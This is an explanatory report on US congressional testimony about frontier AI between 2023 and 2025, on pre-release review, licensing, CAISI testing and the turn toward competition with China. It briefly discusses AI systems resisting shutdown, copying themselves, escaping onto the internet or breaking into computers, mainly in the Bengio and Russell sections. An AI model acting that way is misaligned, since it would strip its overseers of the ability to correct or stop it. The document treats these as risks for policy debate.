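# Frontier AI in Congress: testimony, the framing of risk, and the case for review before release

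## What are frontier models, congressional hearings and pre-release review?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at a given time. The best-known American examples are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini. Since May 2023, committees of the US Congress have questioned the heads of these companies, along with scientists, former employees and outside evaluators, about what such models can do and what should be done about them. Witnesses have repeatedly proposed that the government or an independent body examine a model before its developer releases it. As of December 6, 2026, the federal government tests models before release only if the developer agrees.

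"At or near the highest level" is too vague for a statute, so lawmakers look for something they can measure, such as the computing power used in training. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, printed in the Federal Register (2023), set a provisional threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, presumably because a much smaller specialized model could still help someone make a pathogen. Other definitions use the cost of training or a model's performance on tests of dangerous abilities. The choice of measure affects when a rule can start to apply, because a developer knows roughly how much computing power and money a training run will take before it begins, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists.

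### From training to release

During training, software runs through enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output. This can take months. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests.

Internal testing starts during training and continues after it. Staff measure what the model can do (for example, whether it can write a working attack on a piece of software) and try to provoke it into harmful behavior, known as red-teaming. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still be capable of fulfilling it, and users often find ways around refusals. Developers therefore frequently give government testers versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements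 Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

A developer's employees usually start using a model before customers do. They write code and run experiments with it, and they use it as an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser. A model can stay at this stage, called internal use, indefinitely. The NIST announcement mentions government evaluations of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased.

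The developer may next release the model to selected customers, and then to the public. In most public releases of American frontier models, the developer keeps the parameters on its own computers and people use the model through an app or a programming interface. The developer can then watch for misuse, change the safeguards or withdraw the model. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, so the developer can do none of this once copies have spread. Biden's order named the removal of safeguards as a particular risk of such models, but also recognized their substantial benefits to innovation.

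"Before release" can therefore mean several moments. The executive order that President Donald Trump signed in June 2026 asks for the government to examine a model before it goes to "trusted partners" such as infrastructure companies, while NIST says its agreements cover models before they reach the public. By either point, the developer's staff may have been using the model for months.

### How a hearing works

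The majority party in each chamber chairs that chamber's committees. The chair sets the agenda, calls the hearings, chooses the witnesses and decides their speaking order. In 2023 and 2024, Democrats held the Senate and Republicans held the House. Republicans have held both since 2025, and Democrats take over both on January 3, 2027.

The minority party usually gets some witnesses by informal agreement. In the House, it also has a formal right to call its own witnesses on at least one day of hearings if a majority of its committee members ask before the hearings end. Even then, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), Congress's nonpartisan research staff, the chair controls the logistics and decides whether to administer an oath, and the committee can refuse testimony that strays from the hearing's subject. The chair's choice of subject therefore limits what the minority can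 raise.

Most witnesses come by invitation and are free to decline. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015) notes that most people accept because they see a chance to publicize their views. The witness list for an AI hearing therefore reflects whom the chair wanted to hear and who wanted to testify, so counting witnesses for or against a policy is a poor measure of expert opinion.

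Each witness normally submits written testimony, often one or two days ahead, and then gives a short oral summary, customarily about five minutes long. The written testimony tends to contain the detailed proposals, and committees usually publish it. House rules require witnesses from outside government to disclose recent federal grants and contracts. After the opening statements, each House committee member may question each witness for five minutes, though committees can allow more. This format makes it hard to pursue a technical point fully. Members can send further questions in writing, and the committee may print the answers in the record.

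Most House committees rarely put witnesses under oath, according to the Congressional Research Service, although some traditionally swear in every witness. In the Senate, the Judiciary subcommittee that heard OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in May 2023 swore in its witnesses. The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* explains that even an unsworn witness can commit a crime by knowingly telling a committee something false about a material fact. Swearing in the witness adds exposure to a perjury charge. Neither the false-statement law nor the perjury law requires witnesses to volunteer information or makes a wrong forecast a crime.

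A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Garvey (2021), a lawyer at the Congressional Research Service, told a House Judiciary subcommittee that every standing committee can issue one. The recipient is legally required to comply and risks being held in contempt of Congress for refusing. *Congress's Contempt Power and the Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas* (Garvey, 2017) reports that in recent times Congress has used its contempt power mostly against people who defied a subpoena. Committees authorize subpoenas by majority vote or leave the decision to the chair, in the Senate often with the agreement of the senior minority member. Minority members cannot issue one on their own.

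A dispute over Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, illustrated the difference in November 2026. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, said that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and two cabinet secretaries must testify under oath before the Senate Banking Committee. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that one of the two secretaries, Howard Lutnick of Commerce, had been on the witness list for a December 3 hearing but then came off it. Kim had no means of compelling the testimony he demanded, but his party's committee chairs will have that power from January.

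### Briefings, letters and forums

Hearings are open to the public unless a committee votes to close them, for example to protect national security. Congress also learns a lot outside hearings.

- In a closed briefing, officials or company staff speak to members or their aides in private. A classified briefing can cover the details of a dangerous capability that nobody would describe in public.
- In a transcribed interview, committee members or staff question one person at length, usually in private, with a record of what was said. Three House committees scheduled one with Huang for December 1, 2026.
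- A letter asks a company or agency for answers or documents. Any member can send one, including a member of the minority, but the recipient has no legal duty to reply unless a subpoena follows.
- A forum is a discussion outside the formal committee process. The best-known examples are the AI Insight Forums that Senator Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, held behind closed doors in late 2023.

Public testimony is therefore only part of what lawmakers have heard about frontier AI. It is the part that anyone can check, but it probably underrepresents the most sensitive evidence.

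### Which committees deal with AI

Several congressional committees share jurisdiction over AI. The Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee oversee NIST, the agency that houses the government's testing center. House Energy and Commerce handles consumer protection and much of interstate commerce. The Judiciary committees deal with liability, copyright and the courts. The Armed Services and Intelligence committees cover military and intelligence uses, and the Homeland Security committees cover the defense of civilian networks. Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs handle export controls on chips. The House also has a select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, which can investigate and publicize issues but cannot send bills to the floor.

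These boundaries, which Congress calls jurisdiction, determine which committee receives a bill, and most bills die in committee because the chair never schedules a vote. A committee can hold a hearing on an idea it has no power to advance. For example, a Judiciary subcommittee may hear a day of testimony in favor of licensing AI developers, while a bill letting the Commerce Department issue the licenses would normally go to the Commerce Committee. Jurisdiction also affects how members describe the problem. The same model is likely to be discussed as a consumer product in one committee, as a source of legal claims in another and as a strategic asset in a third.

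### Five forms of pre-release review

Pre-release review covers any examination of a model by government or an independent body before release. Proposals differ a great deal in what they would let the government do. In rising order of government power:

1. Published safety plans. The developer states which dangers it will test for and what results would make it hold a model back, and makes the document public. The government can penalize a company that publishes nothing or breaks its own plan, but officials do not examine the model. California enacted a law of this type in September 2025.
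2. Required independent testing. The developer must let an outside body test the model. Much then depends on who chooses and pays the tester, and on what follows a bad result. A bare duty to test does not stop a release.
3. Early access for government. Official evaluators get the model before release and tell the developer what they find, with no power to stop it. The US has a voluntary version of this. The June 2026 order keeps to the same approach and explicitly prohibits licensing or preclearance requirements, as reported in Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).
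4. Power to block or correct a dangerous model. The developer may release unless officials find a specified danger, in which case they can order a delay, a fix or a withdrawal.
5. Licensing. The developer may not release a model, or in stricter versions may not even train one, until the government gives permission. New drugs already work this way in the United States.

The last two, a power to block and licensing, are easy to confuse because both let the government keep a model off the market. They differ in what happens when the agency does nothing. An understaffed agency with a power to block lets models through unexamined, while one that issues licenses holds up models that may be safe. Anyone who expects the agency to be slow or short of experts has to decide which mistake is worse.

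The ranking is by government power, not by the burden on companies. A long independent audit could burden a developer more than a few weeks of government access. It also matters whether a scheme is voluntary, and early access can be voluntary or compulsory. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. A government can also intervene without a review law. The same analysis mentions that the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

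Other industries combine these forms. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, draws a comparison with car safety, where federal researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national safety standards. But carmakers certify for themselves that new models meet those standards, and they need no federal approval before selling them.

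Liability, the main alternative to all five, is a legal duty to pay for harm after it happens, usually where the victim can show that the company was careless. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it was not at fault. No official has to judge a model in advance, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives the developer a reason to test carefully. But a court can act only once someone has been hurt and can trace the injury to the model, and a company can pay no more than it has. A legislature can adopt both liability and review.

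### What the federal government does now

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of NIST within the Commerce Department, tests frontier models. It began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and took the name CAISI in 2025. In the fall of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). According to its NIST page, its task is to evaluate "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did so in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations.

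CAISI is small for the role that many proposals would give it. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The AP also reported that CAISI had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research on how safely AI systems perform. Officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which worried critics who want CAISI's findings kept free of political pressure. Others thought the move might bring it more prominence and money.

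Biden's order of October 2023 had gone further than voluntary agreements by making some reporting mandatory. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense. The order directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest models to report their training plans, how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and the results of their red-team tests. Those results had to cover whether a model could help with biological weapons, discover software flaws or copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those as well. The reporting section gave officials no right to test a model themselves and no power to stop its release. Trump revoked the whole order on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*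 (2025). The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued on renegotiated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

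## What did witnesses ask of Congress in 2023 and 2024?

The first prominent witnesses wanted much more than the voluntary tests that exist today. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both told senators that powerful new models should have to pass safety tests before release, and several witnesses wanted a licensing agency. Witnesses disagreed about what should trigger a review and who should carry it out. Some thought the law should regulate only how models are used. By the end of 2024 Congress had enacted neither licensing nor mandatory testing.

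### The first hearing, May 2023

On May 16, 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from Altman, Gary Marcus and Christina Montgomery. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a longtime critic of the methods behind such chatbots. Montgomery was IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, opened by playing a clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He and several colleagues said that Congress had waited too long to regulate social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI.

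John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Altman wanted an agency that would license work on models above a certain level of capability and could revoke the license. He also wanted the government to set safety standards, with specific tests that a model had to pass before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Experts from outside both the company and the agency would audit whether the model met the standards.

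Senator Jon Ossoff asked how a law should define the models it covers. Altman said that computing power would be the easiest measure, though the threshold would have to change, for instance by falling as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on abilities, and off the cuff he suggested the ability to manipulate people's behavior or beliefs and the ability to help create new biological agents. A threshold based on abilities works only for a finished model, but Altman wanted licenses to cover development too. A license to begin training would have to rely on computing power or on test results from the developer's previous model.

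Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that a licensing agency would be needed as AI approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. He did not think the models of 2023 needed one. By 2025 he opposed mandatory government approval before release, although models were by then closer to the kind he had wanted to license.

Altman also argued for releasing models early. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for more than six months before release, but he told Senator Chris Coons that the company learned from public use too. He said that releasing systems while they were still weak gave people and institutions time to adjust, whereas building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once would not go well. If he was right, a slow review could harm safety as well as business, since developers might respond with fewer and larger releases.

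Marcus modeled his proposal on the Food and Drug Administration. A drug company has to show that a drug's benefits outweigh its harms before selling it. Marcus wanted AI developers to make a similar safety case to qualified outside scientists before a product reached roughly 100 million people. He did not object to research or to a release to one million or ten million people, where problems might emerge while the developer could still contain them. He also wanted an agency to monitor products after release, with the power to recall them.

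His trigger for review was therefore the size of the audience. That makes sense for the harms he talked about most, such as misinformation and bad medical advice, which grow with the number of users, but less sense for a model that could help one person make a pathogen, because releasing it to a million people would already be too wide.

Marcus also pointed out that if a test's questions, or something close to them, are in a model's training data, a good score may reflect memory more than ability. Reviewers therefore need to know what the developer trained the model on, and companies were not disclosing that.

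### Regulating uses, or letting people sue

Montgomery argued for "precision regulation", which meant regulating particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. The strictest rules would apply to the riskiest uses, such as hiring, lending or elections. Companies would have to assess the effects of those systems, test them for bias and tell people when they were dealing with a machine. She cited the European Union's AI Act, then still in draft, as a similar approach. She thought existing regulators could act sooner in their own fields, so the US did not need a new agency. When Senator Lindsey Graham pressed her on whether companies should need a license to build such tools, she said some potentially should.

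Hirono pointed out that the same chatbot can write a joke or help with election fraud, which makes it hard to decide in advance which products a rule about uses should cover. Coons added that existing regulators lacked money and legal powers, and Montgomery agreed. Her approach of regulating uses works best when a business chooses the use and a regulator can find that business. A bank that uses AI to approve loans is easy to identify. But a criminal who asks a general-purpose model for help with a cyberattack will not file an impact assessment, and the developer may be the last company able to prevent the harm. Much of the case for examining models themselves depends on how seriously one takes harm from such users.

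Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, suggested instead that Congress give people harmed by AI a clear right to sue in federal court. He said that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing law had gaps, leaving it unclear, for example, how a court would deal with billions of pieces of false information rather than a single libel. Hawley answered that the threat of a very large lawsuit is enough to change how a company behaves. Neither man wanted to rule out the other's approach, and Marcus said explicitly that he would keep litigation available.

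### Would licensing protect the companies that asked for it?

Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming before Congress and pleading for regulation. One obvious explanation was that they expected to benefit from it. A license takes money and time, and OpenAI could spare both more easily than a startup could.

When Senator Peter Welch asked about the dangers of a new agency, Altman mentioned rules that a company like his could handle but a smaller one could not. Marcus warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. The result might be rules that do little for safety but keep small competitors out. Blumenthal, who favored an agency, said that without enough scientists of its own, it would be no match for the companies' researchers.

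Altman replied that the burden should fall on the leading companies. He proposed licensing above a high threshold and lighter rules for startups, academic researchers and open-source projects below it. He added that very few companies could afford to train the most capable models, and that a small number would be easier to watch.

This is a good answer for a startup that builds small models or sells products based on someone else's. It doesn't help a new company that wants to train its own frontier model, the competitor OpenAI would have most reason to fear. But such a company would already need a great deal of money. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who testified in July, estimated that training a large model costs about $100 million. License fees and paperwork would probably be small by comparison, and a long wait for approval would hurt more. Self-interest also can't explain all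 of the demand for licensing, because academics with no frontier model to sell supported it too.

### Amodei's forecast about biological weapons

The same subcommittee met again on July 25, 2023, to hear Bengio; Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic; and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. The previous Friday, seven AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, including a promise to test their models before release. Blumenthal welcomed the commitments but called them unspecific and unenforceable.

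Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, grouped AI risks by when he expected them. Bias, privacy and misinformation were already problems, while systems that could escape human control belonged to a more distant and uncertain future. He wanted senators to concentrate on the two to three years in between, when he expected models to become good enough at science that people could misuse them to cause large-scale destruction, above all with biology.

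Amodei's evidence came from a six-month study that Anthropic had carried out with biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google, which protects the public. Anthropic tested whether AI could supply that knowledge. Amodei reported that the models of 2023 could fill in some of the steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from this, he saw "a substantial risk" that models would be able to fill in all the steps in two to three years, unless developers and governments put safeguards in place. At the end of the hearing, he told Hawley that he would aim to have restraints ready for 2025 or 2026, but that there was some chance the danger would come in 2024.

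The extrapolation relied on three trends. The number of chips used to train a model was growing two to five times a year, chip speed doubled every one to two years, and algorithms became about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these rates imply growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or between 30 and 8,000 times over the period of his forecast. This very wide range measures what goes into a model and does not directly show how much more training a model would need to solve a particular laboratory problem.

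Senators also had to take much of the study on trust. Amodei only outlined the results, for understandable reasons, and offered a private briefing. He said that officials Anthropic had briefed found the results disquieting. Their reaction lends the study some support, but it doesn't let anyone else check the method. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in its reputation as the careful developer, but a company that wanted to avoid strict regulation would be unlikely to have volunteered this finding.

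### How the forecast had turned out by 2026

The forecast period ran from July 2025 to July 2026. Just before it began, in May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help someone with a basic scientific education make such a weapon. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

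Outside tests from 2025 gave mixed results. The nonprofit SecureBio and its collaborators wrote a test of practical virology, with questions about laboratory troubleshooting that are hard to answer by looking things up. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%, against 22% for expert virologists answering questions in their own specialties. This fits Amodei's prediction about hard-to-find knowledge quite well. But the research group Active Site then ran a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus. About 5% of those with access to AI models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The trial used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have come out since.

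So Amodei was roughly right about when leading developers would start to treat biological misuse as a serious possibility. The public evidence does not establish that models can supply every missing piece, especially the manual skill. No large-scale AI-assisted biological attack was publicly known by December 6, 2026, but that is a poor test of the forecast, because Amodei predicted what models could do without safeguards, and the main developers added them. They did so under their own policies, since Congress had not passed the testing law he asked for.

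### The tests Amodei wanted

Amodei compared models to cars and airplanes, useful machines that can kill if someone designs them badly or misuses them. He said new models should have to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests", with national security risks first. Tests would take place before release to the public or to customers, and also at regular points during training so that developers could catch a dangerous ability before training went too far. In his oral testimony he added that outside organizations and government security experts should do some of the testing.

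He wrote that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, because developers had such difficulty controlling their systems, and that such a slowdown "may be a necessary outcome". He hoped that companies would instead compete to be the first to pass.

He said the tests were the weakest part of his plan, because the science of testing AI was in its infancy and it was hard to discover everything a model could do without releasing it widely. He told Blumenthal that without better measurement, a regulator would be a rubber stamp. He therefore asked Congress to fund research on testing while also requiring tests. He suggested NIST as the overseer, but said he would accept any agency, new or existing, that acted fast. He also wanted regulators to be able to recall or modify a model, because he expected a dangerous one to pass the tests at least once.

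Blumenthal said one company had used graduate students to test for biological risks, while Anthropic had used leading specialists. Asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers, Amodei agreed that they needed a very high level of expertise, but he was more concerned that the process should be able to change. Researchers sometimes find out later that a test they trusted was no good, he said, and a law that required specific tests would keep the flawed ones in place.

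### What Bengio and Russell added

Bengio's main concern was loss of control, a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he compared giving an AI system a goal to writing a contract. Nobody can foresee every circumstance, so the other party may follow its wording but defeat its purpose. A system may also work out that it can't achieve its goal if someone turns it off, which would give it a reason to resist even though no one had told it to protect itself. He argued that with a sufficiently capable system, people might not get a chance to correct the mistake afterward.

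Bengio concluded that governments should ban powerful systems that are "not convincingly safe", which puts the burden of proof on the developer. Amodei's plan requires a developer to pass a set of tests, whereas Bengio's standard could keep a model off the market simply because nobody knew how to show that it was safe. In his assessment, no advanced system of the time had been shown to be safe against loss of control. At the July hearing, he asked for licenses for people and organizations, independent audits and limits on the release of large open models (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). He estimated that good regulation might cut the probability of a rogue AI by a factor of 100, but he gave no calculation, so the number is best read as a sign of how much he thought regulation could help.

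Bengio was less certain about dates. He thought human-level AI could arrive within a few years or take a couple of decades, and he worried most about an early arrival because governments would need more than five years to prepare.

*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (Russell, 2023) centers on how people can keep power, forever, over entities that become more powerful than they are. Russell supported licensing, outside testing and a national agency, but his most distinctive proposal would apply after release. The law would list unacceptable behaviors, such as a system breaking into other computers, copying itself or helping terrorists build biological weapons. A system that did any of these things would have to leave the market until its developer could show that it would never do so again.

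Russell argued that the threat of a recall would give companies a strong reason to spend their own money on understanding how their products worked. He had seen estimates that investors were putting roughly $10 billion a month into AGI startups, about ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, so no government agency could match the companies' resources. A recall can correct a chatbot that defames people, but it does less against the gravest dangers. It would come too late after an attack with a new pathogen, and nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. Russell wanted recalls in addition to testing, which avoids part of this problem.

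### The Hawley-Blumenthal framework

In September 2023 Hawley and Blumenthal published a short framework for a law. A new independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk purposes such as facial recognition. To keep a license, a company would have to manage risks, test its models before deployment and report incidents. The body could audit companies, and conflict-of-interest rules would apply to its staff.

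The framework combined several earlier proposals, including Altman's licensing agency, some of Montgomery's focus on risky uses, and the right for individuals to sue that Hawley wanted. It also went further than Altman had in May, when he said that current models did not need a license. It left the hard details to later legislation, including what a model would have to score and how quickly the licensing body would have to decide. Its example, GPT-4, also shows how fast a threshold can go out of date. By 2026 anyone could download models well beyond GPT-4, so a rule set at that level would have covered many developers far from the frontier.

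The subcommittee held a hearing on the framework on September 12. Blumenthal invited criticism and hoped to have legislation by the end of the year, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. The legislation did not come by then, and the two senators did not introduce a bill on evaluating advanced AI until 2025.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, supported licensing for advanced models in high-risk settings. He also wanted "safety brakes", meaning ways for people to stop AI systems that control critical infrastructure. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, dismissed uncontrollable AGI as science fiction. He argued that no country or company controlled a chokepoint in AI development, so restrictions in the United States would send the work elsewhere.

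Altman had argued nearly the opposite in May. He thought the United States could set standards that other countries would have to take seriously, because training a frontier model required scarce chips and Washington had considerable power over their supply chain. The disagreement matters for licensing because a license requirement does little if developers can easily avoid it. Both witnesses' companies had a stake in the issue. Nvidia sells the chips that supply controls would restrict, while OpenAI had less to lose from controls on foreign competitors.

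Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, described transparency requirements, efforts to reduce bias and statements of ethical principles as half measures, and wanted Congress to forbid some uses of AI outright. A face recognition system may pass every accuracy test and still give the police more power than a free society should accept. Testing before release can't settle whether to allow such a system, because the system is working as intended.

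### Schumer's closed forums

From September to December 2023, Senator Chuck Schumer and three colleagues from both parties held nine AI Insight Forums. The first brought together Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other executives with labor and civil rights leaders. Schumer told reporters that everyone had raised a hand when he asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI. That role could be anything from a labeling rule to a licensing agency, so the consensus was weaker than it sounded. Hawley and Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to holding the discussions in private.

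The eighth forum, on December 6, covered risk, alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) and "doomsday scenarios", a phrase from its title. Bengio (2023) began *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* by recalling that the most advanced model of 2019 could not reliably count to ten. The participants' written statements are public, but there is no public transcript of their discussion. The forums probably influenced the senators who attended, but they provide only limited evidence of what the participants agreed on.

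### Former employees on relying on the companies' word

By the fall of 2024, developers had made more voluntary commitments, and the subcommittee asked people who had worked inside the companies how much those commitments were worth. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) lists four witnesses at the September 17 hearing: Helen Toner, William Saunders, David Evan Harris and Margaret Mitchell.

Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, had sat on the OpenAI board that fired Altman in November 2023. He returned within days, and she left the board. She testified that her time there had taught her how fragile a company's internal guardrails are when a lot of money is at stake. The nonprofit board had been OpenAI's own safeguard against that problem, and in May 2023 Altman had cited the nonprofit's control to senators as a sign of the company's unusual mission. Toner also said that people inside the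 leading companies took the prospect of smarter-than-human AI much more seriously than outsiders realized. She asked for mandatory disclosure, outside audits, whistleblower protections and more technical experts in government.

Saunders had worked on safety research at OpenAI for three years and resigned because he no longer trusted the company to develop AGI responsibly. He said it had put fast releases ahead of thorough testing. He also said that, for long periods, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers get around the company's access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He cited OpenAI's own assessment that its o1 model, released five days earlier, could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. He saw this as a warning that a developer in a hurry could miss a dangerous ability. He wanted employees to have a safe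 and legal way to take concerns to the government.

Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta, considered voluntary self-regulation a myth. If one company takes a burdensome precaution, its rivals can skip it and release sooner. He urged Congress to act on proposals it already had, including the Hawley-Blumenthal framework. Mitchell, who had co-led an AI ethics team at Google until the company dismissed her in 2021, asked for developers to document what data they used, what they intended a model for and how it performed for different groups of people. Without such records, an outside reviewer can test only the finished product and has little idea where to look for problems.

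Some of these witnesses had left their employers on bad terms, and senators could not easily verify what they said about internal decisions. That difficulty was a large part of their case, because outsiders had no better way to verify the companies' reassurances. Their testimony showed that people with direct experience doubted the voluntary system, but it didn't settle which replacement would work, and the four did not propose a common plan. Witnesses in 2023 had mainly discussed what future models might do, and the insiders shifted the discussion somewhat toward whether developers would find and report what their current models could do.

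### The Senate roadmap and the House report

The two main congressional reports of 2024 made much more cautious recommendations than the 2023 witnesses had. In May, Schumer's group published a roadmap for Senate committees that called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on nonmilitary AI research and development, and for better methods of testing AI, including red-teaming and standards for auditors. The group asked the committees to work out what circumstances would justify requiring a model to be evaluated before deployment. Altman, Amodei and others had suggested specific circumstances a year earlier, such as when a model could help with biological weapons or copy itself, but the group specified none and left the choice to the committees.

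In December 2024 a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a Republican and a Democrat from California, issued a longer report. The task force preferred to move in small steps and let existing agencies regulate AI within their own sectors, an approach much closer to Montgomery's than to Altman's. The report supported work on technical standards and evaluation methods. It found only limited evidence for restricting open models at that time, and it did not recommend a licensing agency or a general requirement to test frontier models before release.

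## Why did competition with China come to the fore in 2025?

Republicans took over the Senate in January 2025. On January 20, Trump returned to office and a Chinese company, DeepSeek, released a model that came close to the best American ones. Over the following year, committee chairs treated AI mainly as a race that the United States had to win, and two executives who had supported licensing in 2023 warned against government approval. Support for testing continued, though mostly for voluntary testing. Some of the most serious questions about losing control of AI came up at a hearing on China.

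### The Senate Commerce hearing, May 2025

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" on May 8, 2025. According to the committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), the purpose was to find ways to "remove restraints on the AI supply chain". The witnesses were Altman; Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD; Michael Intrator, who runs CoreWeave, which rents out computing power; and Brad Smith of Microsoft. All four work for companies that sell AI or the equipment it runs on. The panel had no critic of the industry like Marcus, who sat next to Altman in 2023.

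Cruz opened by presenting a choice between the freedom of the early internet and the "command and control policies of Europe". He pointed out that in the 1990s Congress had regulated the internet lightly and temporarily banned new taxes on internet access. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, disagreed with him about technical standards, which she wanted NIST to help set. But she also wanted the country to move faster, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership* shows that she too called AI a race.

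Smith said the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted would win the competition, since 78% of people live outside both the United States and China. He thought the Chinese company Huawei had shown with 5G networks that whoever arrives first is hard to replace. Altman estimated the American lead at "not a huge amount of time". If the lead is short and early customers stay, even a few months' delay can do lasting damage. Altman said OpenAI had to launch some products late in Europe because of a long process before release.

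Cruz then asked how harmful it would be for America to copy the EU and create a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process". "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied, according to the transcript published by Tech Policy Press. Su and Smith agreed. Smith warned against "pre-approval requirements", although in September 2023 he had supported licensing for advanced models in high-risk settings.

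Cruz's example of such a process was SB 1047, a California bill that he likened to a department of motor vehicles for AI models. He described it as overwhelmingly defeated, but the state legislature passed it in 2024 and the governor vetoed it. The bill would have required frontier developers to share their safety plans and take reasonable care against catastrophes, but not to get a license. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, told Altman that nobody on his side was proposing European-style approval either. The debate had moved a long way since Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a licensing body less than two years before.

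When Schatz asked if self-regulation was enough, Altman said no. He said "some policy is good", but that he had become more afraid of policy going too far. He agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar's suggestion that the riskiest uses should face the strictest rules. He told Senator John Hickenlooper that outside testers were a critical part of OpenAI's process and had found problems its own staff missed. The other three witnesses said the country needed NIST to set standards. Altman said it didn't, but that standards could be helpful.

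Altman said "disastrous" in answer to a question from Cruz that was only about government approval, and he defended testing in the same hearing. But the summary above the Tech Policy Press transcript applied the word to proposals that developers vet their own systems before release. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that summary in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* and asked if OpenAI was planning not to vet its models.

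### What Altman gave up

In 2023, Altman told senators that a licensing agency would be needed as AI approached AGI. In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, his written statement for the Commerce hearing, Altman (2025) was confident of reaching AGI before Trump's term ends in January 2029. The statement includes a short passage on safety that mentions OpenAI's red-teaming, but it does not request an agency.

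He had dropped the idea before he faced Cruz. At a TED conference on April 11, the interviewer asked whether he still believed in it. Altman answered that he had "learned more about how the government works" and that it wasn't quite the right proposal, according to a transcript from The Singju Post, but he did not say what he had learned. He still wanted outside safety tests for very advanced models, and suggested that the companies might work out the system.

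Altman was a little more specific in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from March 2025. He still thought a testing standard for the leading models was good policy, but he worried about regulatory capture and believed most of the world disagreed with him. He found it "a little bit scary" that such a policy seemed unlikely.

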